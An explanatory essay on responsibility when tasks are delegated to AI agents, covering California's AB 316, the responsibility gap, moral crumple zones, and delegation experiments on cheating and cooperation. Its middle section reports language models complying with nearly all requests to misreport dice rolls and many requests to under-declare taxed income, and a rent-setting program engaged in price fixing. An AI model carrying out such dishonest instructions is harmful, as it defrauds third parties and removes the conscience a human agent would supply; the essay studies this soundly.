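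The official commentary calls an electronic agent a tool of the person who employs it, because it has no will of its own. But these programs are self-acting machines, since nobody directs each use of them. The drafters called them tools to settle who is bound by a program's actions, which doesn't depend on how much the program decides. They also foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously rather than just automatically, and expected courts to adapt the law if that happened.

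An owner may have less legal protection against overspending by a program treated as a tool than by a hired gardener. If a gardener with authority to spend £50 orders £500 of fuel, the owner may not be bound by the contract, unless the supplier had good reason to believe the gardener could spend that much. It is less clear that a court would treat a program's spending limit the same way. An owner can avoid this uncertainty by having the program pay with a prepaid card that holds only £50.

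California has dealt with harm to other people more directly. Under its AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that it was unforeseeable, or point to other people's share of the fault.

If an AI system overheats a greenhouse and sets fire to the neighbour's shed, AB 316 bars the owner from arguing in defence that the system decided to do it. The owner can still argue that a careful person would not have expected the fire, so the law does not make every user liable for everything an AI does. A lawyer might try to bring back the barred defence by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what an autonomous system would choose. Courts will have to decide how far that argument can go.

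### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some learning machines do. He held that people are responsible for a machine only if they know enough about how it behaves and can control it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is responsible for defects and the operator for misuse. But a machine that learns changes after it leaves the factory, in response to what it encounters, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do or control it well enough to be responsible. Matthias thought society would have to stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not bridge.

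The best reply is that people can know a machine is unpredictable before they release it. They may not foresee the particular accident, but they can foresee that accidents of that kind may happen and ask whether the benefits justify the risk. We judge the owner of an excitable dog in the same way. The owner need not have known whom the dog would bite, only that it might bite someone if it ran loose.

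This reply is especially strong against manufacturers. Suppose that a learning heater has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a fire in any year. A single owner could reasonably ignore that. A company that has sold 50,000 of them should expect about five fires a year, and if the fires are independent, the chance of a year with none is

(1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.007

or less than 1 percent. The company can't say which greenhouse will burn, but it can be almost certain that one will.

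Responsibility can also mean several things. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that people's ways of holding one another responsible are varied and flexible enough to cope with self-acting machines. A neighbour who has lost a shed may want an explanation, repairs or a promise to change the heater, and the company can provide all of these even if it did nothing morally wrong.

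Matthias's argument still holds in a narrower form. If the company tested the heater thoroughly and the risk was worth taking, the fire may be nobody's fault, like one started by lightning. The law can still require the company or its insurer to pay, but payment is a poor answer when the harm calls for punishment. If a learning weapon killed a village of civilians after everyone involved had taken reasonable care, compensation would not satisfy people who wanted someone convicted. They might also doubt that releasing the weapon could ever have been reasonable, and by the reply to Matthias, they should then blame the decision to release it.

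Wanting a culprit can lead people to blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

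One of Elish's cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the light on the control panel indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought it was shut and cut back the emergency cooling. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the startled crew put the aircraft into a stall. In both accidents people made serious errors while working with misleading or confusing information, in a system that had left them only the hardest part of the job.

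People supervise reliable machines poorly, so it is fair to blame a supervisor only for what that person could have noticed and stopped. An employee who approves requests all day may mainly give the company someone to blame for each mistake. Under AB 316, a company can no longer blame the AI's autonomy in a Californian court, but it can still argue that someone else was partly at fault, and that may be the employee who approved the request.

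### Vague goals and cheating

These rules deal with harm after it has happened, but delegation may also change what people ask for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) mainly argues that open delegation, which leaves the means to the machine, lets people profit from cheating without having to ask for it explicitly.

Köbis and colleagues tested this with a game of dice. Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, whatever the true roll. The true rolls added up to 35, so someone who reported ten sixes earned 60 cents, 25 more than for an honest report. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

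| Who reported, and how participants instructed the program | What a participant had to do to cheat | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, with no program | Enter a false number | About 95% |
| A program following exact rules | State which false number to report for a roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Pick a set of examples that contained false reports | About 50% |
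| A program with a goal | Turn a dial away from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants in the delegation groups choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their results were very similar.

Part of the drop comes from how the researchers counted. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been honest 14 percent of the time, close to the 15 percent in the experiment. A participant who set the dial one notch from full accuracy also counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the sizes of the reported numbers instead, so the number of settings does not explain the whole drop.

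In the next study, 390 people each wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine. By their own classification, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as when people set exact rules. There was no clear sign that people asked for more cheating from machines. Human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating across the dice game and a later tax task, although refusing cost them money. In the dice game, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79 percent.

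This difference in compliance matters even if nobody becomes more willing to cheat. Of the 390 people, 55 asked a machine for full cheating, or about 14 in every 100. Human agents would carry out about six of those 14 requests at 40 percent compliance, and machines would carry out about 13 at 95 percent. A delegator who switches from a human agent to a machine therefore loses the safeguard of the agent's conscience, usually without noticing.

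In the tax task, people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with a 35 percent tax going to the Red Cross. Machines complied with about 60 percent of the requests to declare nothing. People also asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from human agents. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9 percent of the income and human agents to declare 85.0 percent.

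Köbis and colleagues added warnings to the models' instructions. General reminders about fairness had little effect on most of the models. An explicit ban on misreporting the dice, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best. Such a ban has to name the particular kind of cheating, so someone must anticipate it. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and today's may refuse more often, but that is not guaranteed. In these tests, GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the warnings.

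Only a few cents were at stake, so the percentages are a poor guide to what people would do with a large tax bill. The researchers do mention commercial cases that look similar. In one, a rent-setting program sold on the promise of "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" engaged in unlawful price fixing. Its users did not have to meet and agree on rents, but by the reasoning in *Katko* that should make no difference, because they used a program to do what they could not lawfully have done in person.

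### Deciding before the moment comes

Other experiments found that people behaved better when they acted through a machine. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019), participants imagined travelling in a car that had stopped, and had to choose between their own comfort and the common good when deciding whether to run the air conditioning.

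A made-up example shows the conflict. Suppose four people each gain 3 units of comfort from running an air conditioner, and each running air conditioner does 2 units of environmental damage to every one of the four. Whoever switches one on has a net gain of 3 − 2 = 1, whatever the others do. But if all four switch theirs on, each ends up with 3 − 8 = −5, when each would have had 0 if all had left them off.

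In the first experiment, 96 Americans played ten rounds in groups of four. Half made each choice in the moment, and the others programmed a self-driving car in advance. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* reports that those who programmed the car were significantly more likely to leave the air conditioning off, regardless of how selfish or selfless they considered themselves.

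Carne's *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* describes five experiments with 1,225 volunteers in all. The second suggested that people who programmed their cars cooperated more because immediate rewards mattered less to them. In the third, participants could reprogram the car during the game and still cooperated more. In the fourth, they adjusted their programs to how the others behaved. The fifth found the same effect in an abstract version of the dilemma with no cars.

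*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also found that people cooperated more when they programmed a vehicle in advance than when they dealt with others directly. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues used a game in which group members face a shared loss if they contribute too little. Groups contributed more and succeeded more often when artificial agents played for them, although participants had expected the agents to contribute less. The effect was weaker in groups that mixed people and agents.

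Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works here as a commitment, which keeps people from giving in to temptation or retaliating when they feel betrayed. Commitment can't be the whole explanation, because people in de Melo and colleagues' third experiment could change their programs and still cooperated more. Thinking about all the rounds at once may be enough to make comfort in any single round seem less important.

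Automation can make people more or less considerate of each other. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* reports experiments in which 300 people, in pairs, drove robotic vehicles by remote control. Drivers gave way to each other more when they had automatic braking, but automatic steering led them to stop taking turns and act in their own interest. Both systems helped avoid collisions, but automatic steering removed the need to reach an agreement with the other driver.

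### How both results can hold

Air conditioning offers comfort now, while its downsides come later and fall partly on others, so deciding beforehand weakens the temptation. The dice game involved no such rush of temptation. About 95 percent of people were already honest when they reported for themselves, so deciding in advance could have raised honesty by five percentage points at most.

The two games also involved different kinds of bad behavior. Running the air conditioning is selfish but not dishonest. Someone who rolls a two and enters a six has to see themselves as a liar, which is easier to avoid when they can turn a dial to "maximize profit" instead. People programming the car had no similarly vague option, because they chose directly whether the air conditioning would be on or off.

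People may behave better when delegation separates the decision from an immediate temptation, and worse when it lets them avoid stating what they are asking for. One result does not fit this explanation well. People who gave the dice program exact rules had to state each lie in advance, yet only about 75 percent of them were honest, a drop that Köbis and colleagues had not predicted. Writing one dishonest rule may be easier than telling ten lies in person. The clearest test would be one experiment that varied both the timing of the decision and the vagueness of the instruction.

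The designer of a delegated system usually controls how people give it instructions and when. A tax program could offer a dial running from "accurate" to "largest refund", or it could make users enter each figure themselves. The dial is quicker but would probably produce more false returns. An energy program that asked households in spring how warm to keep the house in winter might save more fuel than one that asked on a cold evening. Carne also reports the researchers' warning that owners may not decide how a self-driving car behaves, since manufacturers and governments have their own interests in it. A manufacturer that sets the air conditioning for every car it sells decides for thousands of owners, who may never learn that there was a choice.
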